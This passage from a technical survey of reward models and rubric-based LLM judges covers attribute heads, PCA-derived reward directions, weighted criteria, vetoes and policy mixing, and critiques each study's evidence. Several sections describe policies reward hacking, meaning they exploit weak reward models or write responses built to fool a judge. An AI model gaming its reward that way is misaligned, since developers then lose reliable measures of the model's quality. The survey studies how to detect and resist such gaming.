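Splitting the score can't be the main cause of this weakness, because scalar models shared it. The best scalar model in the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. Neither type of model reliably found the mistakes. However, a developer who sees a high score labelled "correctness" may wrongly conclude that the model has checked the answer.

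### Training both kinds of output together

High-quality attribute ratings are scarce, while preference pairs are plentiful. SMORM, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, trains one network on both. The network has a scalar head that learns from preference pairs and a set of attribute heads that learn from ratings. The total loss is the sum of the two familiar ones:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs + squared error on the ratings

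The two datasets don't have to contain the same prompts or responses. After training, a developer can use the scalar head's score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two. Each option needs only one pass through the network.

The researchers offer a theorem to explain why the scalar head alone might be enough. Under certain conditions, every response satisfies

mean attribute score ≥ c × scalar score − ε

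where c and ε are constants. A high scalar score would then guarantee a certain level of average quality across the attributes.

The proof replaces both losses with squared errors, which gives an exact formula for each head's best weights. It then splits the attribute heads' weights into a part in the same direction as the scalar head's weights and a remainder. The first part contributes c times the scalar score. The remainder can lower the result by at most ε, because the theorem assumes that the network's representations have a limited size.

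The theorem also assumes that the representations vary in every direction, that both heads have reached their best possible weights, and that the attribute ratings, taken together, do not run against the preference direction. Much of the conclusion comes from this last assumption, which is plausible for helpfulness and correctness but would fail if the preference data rewarded something that the attribute raters marked down. The assumption also allows the overall relationship to be exactly zero, in which case c is zero and the scalar score provides no guarantee.

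Even when c is positive, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 2. A response with a scalar score of 3 must have a mean attribute score of at least −0.5, and one with a scalar score of 1 must have at least −1.5. The first response could have a mean of −0.5 and the second a mean of 1. A higher scalar score raises the minimum but doesn't guarantee a higher mean. A high verbosity score can also offset a low correctness score in the mean. The researchers give no values of c or ε for a trained model, so the theorem shows only that their explanation is possible.

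According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads when there is enough data, because each set of labels adds information about the shared network's parameters and so makes the estimates less variable. This requires one set of parameters to suit both tasks. If the tasks need different parameters, the extra labels can increase the error.

#### Best-of-n selection and policy training

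In the main experiment, the researchers built reward models on Gemma 2B using 80,000 preference pairs and ratings from HelpSteer2. They kept only ratings for examples that were also in the preference data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. To test the reward models on unfamiliar requests, they took the prompts for best-of-n selection and policy training from a different collection. They measured the real gain with a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters.

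One comparison averaged the scores of two separately trained models, a scalar model and an attribute model. When the combination was used to train a policy with PPO, the gold score rose steadily, and the combination beat two other methods for resisting reward hacking, including ODIN. In best-of-n selection, with up to 405 responses per prompt, it did worse than the scalar model alone, because the attribute model was too weak and averaging in its scores led to worse choices.

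Joint training did better than all the alternatives in both tests. The scalar head alone performed about as well as the average of the scalar and attribute heads, which suggests that the attribute scores contained little useful information that the scalar score lacked. The attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared network during training.

The gold model may have contributed to this result, because it is itself a single-score model trained on preferences and might not reward whatever the attribute scores add. The advantage of joint training over ordinary training also depended on the size of the reward model. With reward models built on Mistral 7B, the plain scalar model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still performed better.

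Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the trained policies' responses to 500 prompts. The policy trained against the joint model's scalar head won 75.7% of comparisons with the one trained against an ordinary scalar model, and lost 23.8%. When the reward models were trained on ten times as many preference pairs and a larger set of ratings from GPT models, it won 71.3%. They told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, so longer responses may have had an advantage. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so the policies could move away from the starting model without penalty, which made the test unusually hard on weak reward models.

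#### What joint training did to the attribute scores

Joint training improved the attribute heads' benchmark scores more than the scalar head's. With Mistral 7B, 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, it raised the scalar head's RewardBench score from 68.5 to 77.8. The mean of the attribute scores rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench.

Some of this gain required no new human judgements. In a smaller experiment, the researchers created preference pairs from the attribute ratings. Training on both the ratings and these pairs raised the mean attribute score's accuracy on RewardBench from 51.3 to 56.8, which is still close to guessing.

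They also examined individual attributes on RM-Bench. For each attribute, they subtracted the wrong response's score from the right response's score and averaged the differences, in normalised units. The response with the more elaborate style is the right one in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs.

| Attribute and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ratings only | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
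| Correctness, joint | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Verbosity, ratings only | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity, joint | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When the model was trained on ratings alone, its correctness score was on average no higher for right answers than for wrong ones if the two were written in the same style. If the styles differed, the score was higher for the plainer response, whether that response was right or wrong, so it behaved like a measure of style. After joint training, the score was higher for the right answer by almost the same amount in all three cases. This is the study's best evidence that an attribute score came to measure the attribute it was named after, and the improvement came from preference pairs rather than attribute ratings.

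The jointly trained model gave the shorter response a higher verbosity score in both easy pairs, where the right response is longer, and hard pairs. A measure of verbosity should score the longer response higher, so the preference data may have turned this score into something closer to a reward for brevity.

The researchers used these attribute scores to explain reward hacking. When scored by the jointly trained model's attribute heads, the policy trained against an ordinary scalar model improved only in complexity and verbosity, and got worse in helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy trained against the joint model's scalar head improved on all five. But the same network provided both the training score for that policy and its assessment, so an independent measure of each attribute would be more convincing.

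### Finding attributes without ratings

Another approach looks for separate aspects in preference pairs that have no attribute ratings. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, call the result Decomposed Reward Models. They start with a frozen network and about 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they subtract the representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

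z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

where φ is the network's representation of a prompt and response, a list of 2,048 numbers for Gemma 2B. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a set of final-layer weights, which produces a score for any response. No further training is needed.

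The method makes little use of people's choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, but the analysis works with products of the entries of z, which stay the same. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which the researchers subtract first. The directions therefore describe how paired responses differ, which is not necessarily how people choose between them. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so labelled examples are needed to tell whether a direction related to humour rewards or penalises jokes.

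To find out what the directions represent, the researchers tested the first 100 on RPR, the dataset of context-dependent preferences described earlier. With a reward model built on Gemma 2B, direction 9 picked the better response in 96.4% of pairs about humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary scalar head. On storytelling, direction 12 reached 82.5% and the scalar head 66.2%.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 100 directions using the test results. If all 100 directions performed at chance, independently of one another, the best would be expected to reach about 64% on 80 pairs, which is about the size of the smallest categories. The reported accuracies are well above that, so the directions contain relevant information.

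The names are harder to justify. Direction 9 was the best for humour and tied for the best on user-friendliness, while direction 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Either direction could have two names, or a broader one, such as "informal", that covers both uses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each direction represents.

The directions may also not match human concepts because principal component analysis produces scores that are uncorrelated across the pairs it analyses. The attributes people rate often correlate strongly, as correctness and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2. Two correlated attributes can't each have their own principal component, so the analysis has to mix them or split them in some other way.

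The directions can still be useful without names. In a second experiment, the researchers combined 100 of them to fit a new preference, using only five labelled pairs. Directions that predicted those pairs better received more weight. The table gives average accuracy over five RPR categories. For random directions, it gives the result from the better of two ways of generating them.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
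|---|---|---|
| One trained scalar head, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, adapted | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, adapted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Random directions provided 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained with Gemma 2B and 3.1 of the 8.7 points gained with Llama 3 8B. Much of the benefit therefore came from adjusting many scores to a few examples, which the scalar head could not do. Principal components did better than random directions, but this doesn't show that each component represents a recognisable human value.

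Testing whether a direction's name is accurate would require controlled edits. If a direction measures humour, adding a joke should change its score, while correcting a fact or shortening a paragraph should barely change it. A developer who wants to know why a response scored badly needs this test, but it isn't necessary for fitting a user's choices.

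## Written criteria judged one at a time

A written criterion states the question the evaluator must answer, in words that a developer can read and change. This makes it more direct than a learned attribute score, whose name doesn't determine what it measures. Lists of such criteria are called rubrics, a term from education, where teachers use them to mark essays.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *analytic* rubrics, which grade each dimension of quality on a scale, from *atomic* rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. "How clear is the explanation, from 1 to 5?" belongs in an analytic rubric, and "Does the response give the dose in milligrams?" in an atomic one. Criteria can also cover things that users expect but don't state. For the manager who wants a shorter rejection email, a rubric could include "keeps a kind tone",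 if the rubric's writer thinks of it.

### From verdicts to a score

A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts. Positive criteria describe what a good response does, and negative criteria describe faults. A simple formula gives credit both for meeting the former and for avoiding the latter:

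score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

Suppose a user asks how to take a painkiller, and a judge checks two responses against four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
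| Suggests doubling the dose if the pain continues | −4 | Yes | No |

The absolute weights add up to 14. Response A earns 5 + 3 = 8 and scores 8/14, or 0.57. Response B earns 5 + 2, plus 4 for avoiding the fault, and scores 11/14, or 0.79.

If the developer cuts the penalty to −1, both responses score 8/11. At −0.5, A scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the rubric can select the worse response even when the judge answers every question correctly. Someone has to decide how bad the advice to double the dose is compared with leaving out the waiting time. In a scalar reward model, that decision is implicit in the parameters. A rubric makes it explicit in the weights, where people can inspect and dispute it, but still combines the verdicts into one score.

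Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a negative criterion can always be rewritten as a positive one, such as "does not suggest doubling the dose" with a weight of 4, so negative weights are a convenience. Subtracting 4 for the fault instead would leave B ahead by the same 3 points before division. However, an empty response scores 4/14, or 0.29, under the formula above because it avoids the fault, whereas it would score 0 under subtraction. This matters to a developer who keeps every response above a fixed threshold, but not to GRPO, which rescales the rewards of all responses to the same prompt.

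### Ties

A judge that answers only yes or no often gives two responses the same score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that with plain yes-or-no verdicts, 29% of pairs tied on InfoBench and 26% on IFBench, two tests of instruction following. The paper uses a weighted average instead.

To break the ties, they replace each verdict with the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false". If the probability of "true" on a criterion is 99% for one response and 60% for another, the responses score 0.98 and 0.20 instead of 1 each.

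This method ranked 98 of 140 tied pairs correctly on InfoBench and 68 of 115 on IFBench, but it also made a few correct verdicts wrong. Over all pairs, the published counts imply an accuracy of 84% on InfoBench and 71% on IFBench. Breaking ties at random and leaving the other verdicts unchanged would have given about 78% and 70%. The judge's confidence therefore helped on InfoBench but added almost nothing on IFBench.

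Comparing two responses directly is another way to avoid ties. Some systems go further and let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall verdict. With no explicit weights, the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

### Criteria from good and bad responses

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare a preferred response with a rejected one and write a rubric of criteria that explain the difference. The model writes *hard rules* for requirements stated in the prompt and *principles* for general qualities such as sound reasoning. It then judges the pair again using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the original label. They use the remaining rubrics to train one model to write criteria from the prompt alone and another to compare two responses using those criteria. The two models together form Rubric-RM.

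In one test case, the response had to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics chose a longer, more colourful response that broke the limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose the response that kept to it.

The filter has the same weakness as a single preference label, since a rubric about polish can pass as easily as one about accuracy.

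Rubric-RM's writer and judge also learn separately, so the training doesn't favour criteria that this judge can apply well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the two alternately and call the result Rubric-ARM. While the writer stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for choosing the response labelled as better and for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer earns a reward of 1 whenever its rubric leads the judge to the right choice.

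Training the judge before the writer gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 72.4% for the reverse order. An unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy signal, because a good rubric can still lead to a wrong verdict. If the judge is right with probability p under a given rubric, the variance of the writer's reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. Removing the reward for addressing every criterion lowered the average accuracy to 72.6%.

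Rubric-ARROW uses a similar alternating scheme, but its judge scores each response on its own. Since those scores vary from run to run, the judge's training compares each score for one response with the average of several scores for the other. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the true gap is Δ, the chance of getting the order right with n runs is

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

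where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap equals the standard deviation, this chance is 76% with one run and 83% with eight. Jiang and colleagues also penalise long or repetitive rubrics, which raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.1%.

All three systems start from Qwen3-8B and share ten tests. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over five runs.

| Evaluator | Average accuracy | Vote of five |
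|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write criteria and compare | 58.9% | – |
| RM-R1-7B, best earlier judge of similar size | 61.7% | – |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% | 76.2% |

These gains over the baselines are large, but five of the ten tests are about following explicit instructions, where a checklist should help most. Rubric-RM beat RM-R1-7B by an average of 13.0 points on those five and 3.7 points on the other five, including only 1.5 points on RM-Bench's chat pairs. RM-R1-7B also builds on the older Qwen2.5, and Chen and colleagues list RM-R1 among the methods that use analytic rubrics, so it isn't a baseline without criteria. The main comparison doesn't include a Qwen3-8B judge trained on the same preference pairs without rubrics, so it can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the training.

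Rubric-ARM, whose judge gives an overall verdict, did slightly better than Rubric-ARROW, which combines separate verdicts by formula. The two also differ in other ways, but the result is no evidence that a visible formula makes the choices more accurate. The formula's advantages are that it gives each response its own score and lets a developer see how that score was calculated.

Xu and colleagues also tested Rubric-ARM on WritingPreferenceBench, the creative-writing benchmark, where it scored 63.2%. RM-R1-7B scored 59.8% in their test, which casts further doubt on its disputed original score of 81.8% on the English pairs.

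### Adapting general principles to each pair

A rubric written from the prompt alone can miss what distinguishes the two responses being compared. *Open Rubric System* describes OpenRS, a method that writes a new rubric for every pair. It starts from a document of general principles, which sets out how to choose and weight criteria. A language model lists the main differences between the two responses and turns the principles into weighted criteria that address those differences. For each criterion, the judge compares the responses on a scale from −2 (A is much worse than B) to +2 (A is much better). A program then takes the weighted average of these scores.

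Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and A is slightly better than B on the first, much worse on the second and equal on the third. The weighted average is (5 × 1 + 3 × −2 + 2 × 0) / 10 = −0.1, so B wins narrowly. A large disadvantage on a less important criterion can outweigh a small advantage on a more important one, which a yes-or-no rubric could not express.

The judge needs no special training, but its principles are fitted to about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. Another language model repeatedly adds, deletes and rewrites the principles, and a search keeps the versions that bring the judge's verdicts closest to the human labels. Going back to the original principles lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 90.7% to 85.4%. Leaving out the step of listing the differences first lowered the average over four benchmarks from 89.4% to 87.5%, and scoring each response separately lowered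 it to 86.1%.

| Evaluator | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese part | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS, Qwen3 235B judge | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3 8B judge | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

PPE contains human votes from Chatbot Arena, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In the main comparison, OpenRS scores 89.4 and the best scalar model in the table scores 84.3, but the OpenRS judge has almost 30 times as many parameters. The table omits the strongest version of Skywork-Reward-V2, whose RM-Bench results, given earlier, average 96.0%.

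The two evaluators built on Qwen3 8B allow a fairer comparison. OpenRS was well ahead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and about 3 points behind on the other two benchmarks. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both contain many problems with a right answer, which a judge can work through in text before deciding. Some of OpenRS's lead may therefore come from reasoning rather than criteria. Having the same judge compare the same pairs without a rubric would test this, but these results don't include that comparison.

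### Splitting broad criteria

If all good responses meet a criterion, it can't help choose between them. Shen and colleagues address this with recursive splitting. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample responses to a prompt, and a language model proposes criteria based on the prompt and the samples. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. For example, "explains how to take the medicine" might become "gives the dose in milligrams" and "gives the maximum for one day".

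One filter then rejects proposed criteria that largely repeat existing ones, and a second rejects those that favour responses from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over those from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20. The second filter needs no human labels, but it would keep a criterion that rewards fluent style, because GPT-4o also writes more fluently than the weak model.

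The researchers tested the rubrics on 350 JudgeBench pairs and about 10,200 PPE pairs. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o as the judge.

| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines rubrics in rounds | 67.6% | 66.4% |
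| Recursive splitting, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive splitting, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Recursive splitting, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, criteria written from the prompt alone lowered JudgeBench accuracy from 57.4% to 41.5%, while the full method raised it to 64.8%. Splitting a judgement into criteria evidently makes it less accurate when the criteria are poor.

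Much of the gain on JudgeBench depends on which model writes the sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, the full method reached 62.3%, so 11.0 of the 17.7 points came from adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's samples. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of reasoning in the samples. Another possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model, and when its samples contain the right answer to a mathematics problem, the criteria can reveal that answer to the judge. The improvement on PPE is harder to explain this way, because its pairs come from ordinary conversations that often have no single right answer.

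### Criteria that count the same thing twice

The weighted formula treats each criterion as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose somebody adds "explains how to space out the doses" to the painkiller rubric, also with a weight of 3. This repeats the criterion about waiting between doses, which A meets and B doesn't. The total weight rises to 17, and both responses now score 11/17. With one more duplicate, A wins by 14/20 to 11/20, even though the penalty for its dangerous advice is still −4. A wins because three criteria now cover waiting times, although nobody decided that waiting times matter more than overdoses.

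Language models that write long rubrics are likely to produce overlapping criteria. Deleting near-duplicates helps, but criteria with different wording can still overlap. For instance, "cites evidence" and "supports its conclusions" will usually get the same verdict.

Shen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights. They show that, under certain assumptions, the probability of choosing the wrong response is at most

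exp(−½ × (Σ wμ)² / V)

where w is a criterion's weight, μ is how strongly its verdicts track the right choice, and V is the variance of the weighted errors. Suppose three criteria are equally informative, with μ = 1 and an error variance of 1, but two of them always make the same mistakes. With equal weights, the ratio in the formula is 3²/5 = 1.8. Halving the weights of the two duplicates raises it to 2²/2 = 2, the same as for two independent criteria. Counting something twice therefore makes the bound worse than leaving the duplicate out.

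In practice, nobody knows μ without labelled data. The researchers use unlabelled responses to estimate how strongly the criteria correlate, then reduce the weight of correlated criteria with a standard statistical transformation called whitening. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, each correlated criterion gets about 0.75 times the weight of the third. Together they count about 1.5 times as much as the third, instead of twice as much.

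This correction scored 0.9 points higher on JudgeBench than weights chosen by a language model, a difference of only about three pairs. The gain of 1.1 points on PPE is more convincing because that test is much larger. The correction also risks discarding useful evidence when it reduces the weight of two criteria that agree, because unlabelled data alone can't show whether they agree because they repeat each other or because both are good indicators of response quality.

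### Serious faults and vetoes

A weighted sum lets strengths compensate for faults. In the original painkiller rubric, a response that meets all three positive criteria but also suggests doubling the dose scores 10/14, or 0.71. It ranks above a response that gives only the correct dose and avoids the fault, which scores 9/14, or 0.64.

Jiang and colleagues found a real example in a question about the difference between birding and bird watching. A competing system generated several criteria about superficial qualities such as conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. The judge identified one response as factually wrong, but it still won because it met most of the other criteria. Longer rubrics can make this worse because, with equal weights, a single criterion is worth about 14% of the score in a rubric of 7 and only 5% in a rubric of 20.

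Raising the penalty is a clumsy fix. To make any response with the dangerous advice lose, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the combined weight of everything else. An empty response would then beat a complete one that contained the fault. That is arguably right when the fault is advice that could poison someone, but not when it is a spelling mistake.

A veto, or gate, treats the most important criteria separately. OpenRS can do this for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version to questions about images. Its method, RLR³, labels every criterion as essential or additional. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. It also drops to zero if the response repeats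 endlessly or mixes languages. If the criterion against advising someone to double the dose were essential, A would score 0 and B would win, however small the penalty.

Gates also have drawbacks. If every response to a prompt fails an essential criterion, they all get zero, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt because it relies on differences between rewards. Somebody still has to decide which criteria are essential, which is a cruder version of the same value judgement.

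Essential criteria also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. One wrong verdict shifts a weighted sum a little, but on an essential criterion it can remove the whole reward. RLR³'s trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria. Each response had about three criteria, and the judge got all of them right for 87.3% of responses. If errors were independent, a judge with the same per-criterion accuracy would get a 20-criterion rubric entirely right only 36% of the time.

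Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by giving part of the judging to a program. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. They tested this on 1,000 responses designed to be wrong or misleading. For responses written to fool the judge, the rate of undeserved credit was 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it. It rose to 22.4% when the model extracting the value could see the correct one. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in every case, so testing only on those would have missed the difference. Policies can learn to exploit such weaknesses in a judge during training, as a later section describes.

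RLR³'s gate can be harsher than it looks, because the method first rescales each criterion's scores within a group of responses to make small differences more visible. If all the scores are above the pass mark, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a task has two essential criteria, and the best response in the group scores 0.99 on both while the worst scores 0.95 on both. Rescaling turns each 0.95 into 0.5. By the published rules, the worst response then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and gets no reward. This can't happen with plain yes-or-no verdicts.

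RLR³ nevertheless trained better policies than a reward for the final answer alone. The starting model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. After training on each of three datasets, it averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR³, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the simpler reward. These comparisons change the criteria, the rescaling and the gate together, so they don't show how much the gate contributed. The researchers also used the same 15 benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint for each method, which probably makes all the scores after training somewhat too high.

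### Mixing policies instead of rewards

All these remedies still give the policy a single reward to learn from. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that conflicting goals then compete within each update, and the resulting compromise serves none of them well. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. To save memory, all the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix.

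The policies combine when the model writes. Each one gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and PRISM computes

mixed logit = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz⁻

Here z₁ to zₙ are the logits from the policies for the n rewards, z⁻ is the logit from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. Suppose one policy is helpful and another is safe, and both α weights and γ are 1. A token that begins a set of dangerous instructions might get 3 from the helpful policy, −2 from the safe policy and 2 from the negative policy, for a total of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. A token that begins safe advice might get 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, making it far more likely.

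Choosing the weights still requires a value judgement. In the paper's derivation, the ideal mixture is the policy that would result from training on a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failing any of them. The goals do interfere less during training, though, and a developer can adjust the balance afterwards without retraining. The derivation is exact for whole responses, but mixing one token at a time only approximates it.

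Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three ways of combining rewards on science questions. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for using the required format. The table gives the average of their format and accuracy measures over two tests. GDPO rescales each reward before adding them up.

| Starting model | Sum of rewards | Product of rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
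| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The 71.3 for Qwen2.5 1.5B appears to be a mistake. One of the averages behind it doesn't match its components, and correcting that average lowers the score to 65.9 and PRISM's lead from 8.0 points to 2.6. PRISM's largest lead, with DeepSeek-R1, came mostly from format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's responses had the required format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while its accuracy was only about 2 points higher than the best of them. With the strongest starting model, PRISM's overall lead was 0.6 points.

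The table also provides a rough test of vetoes, because multiplying rewards works much like a veto when either reward is zero. Multiplying did better than adding with DeepSeek-R1 but worse with both Qwen models, so a veto isn't a safe default even with only two goals.

PRISM has not been tried on long rubrics. A rubric of 20 criteria would need 21 policies, and the computation for each token grows with the number of policies. It would be more practical to group the criteria under a few broad goals, such as helpfulness and safety, and train one policy for each goal. The criteria within each group would still need weights.

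## Whether separate judgements pick the better response more often

A fair test of separate judgements keeps the judge and its inputs the same and changes only how the judge reaches its verdict. Many comparisons of rubric systems with ordinary judges also change the training or the underlying model, so they can't isolate the effect of the criteria. Several studies from 2026 come closer, with results ranging from large gains to clear losses. The results depend mainly on who wrote the criteria and whether the criteria cover what determines the right verdict.

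### Splitting the answer or the reference

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Every method used a single call, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, which makes this an unusually clean test of splitting the judgement, although the judges weren't choosing between two responses.

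In a *claim check*, the judge lists the claims in the candidate and looks for each one in the reference. In a *coverage check*, it lists the claims in the reference and looks for each one in the candidate. A combined method does both. In the holistic method, the judge receives a short rubric that mentions correctness and completeness, and an instruction not to break the answer into claims.

The questions came from three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations, QAMPARI has questions with many answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. Token counts include input and output.

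| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Claim check | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Coverage check | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Both checks | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the claim check was 7.3 to 15.5 points less accurate than holistic judging for the four judges tested. The coverage check, which Zhang ran with three of them, was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate.

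A judge that checks only the claims in an answer can miss what the answer leaves out. For one ASQA question, the reference covers both the passage and the ratification of the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, but the candidate gives only the date of ratification. A judge doing a claim check lists that one claim and confirms it, so it misses the omission that a coverage check would find. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of incomplete ASQA answers with the claim check and 87% with the coverage check. In a smaller test with two other judges, the claim check still did worse than holistic judging after completeness was added to its instructions.

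Wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, so the error is in a claim in the candidate answer. The claim check was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than holistic judging on TruthfulQA, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

Much of the size of the ASQA result comes from how Zhang made the labels. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and the partially supported ones contained half of the answers in the reference, so a coverage check measures almost exactly what the label measures. When Zhang had two language models write the answers, the coverage check marked most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete, although some of them may have left something out.

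Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were true but incomplete. Against these labels, the order of the three methods reversed for every judge. The claim check got 54 or 55 right, holistic judging 52 or 53, and the coverage check 50 to 52. This shows that the best way to split a judgement depends on whether an omission counts as a fault. It isn't evidence that claim checks are better in general, because the differences are tiny and one person set the labels.

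Most open-ended prompts have no reference answer. A rubric can take its place, but it reveals an omission only if the rubric's writer thought to include the missing item.

### Criteria from experts and from models

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 response pairs from existing benchmarks and had experts write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. Most of these rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each judge then chose between the two responses without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric.

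| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for Qwen3-8B. When the model wrote a rubric before judging, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.4% to 78.0% on the original RewardBench. Telling it to treat the rubric only as an AI-generated reference did not solve the problem.

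Much of the conflict comes from how RubricBench selected its pairs. It looked for pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. It also kept prompts with several requirements and pairs on which judge models reasoned badly. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would have raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 38.8% to 50%, but its own rubric raised it to 57.8%, so the criteria did more than stop it favouring the wrong responses. GPT-4o mini remained below 50% even with its rubric. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B started at 57.0%, more than twice the score for guessing, so a poor rubric could reduce its accuracy much further.

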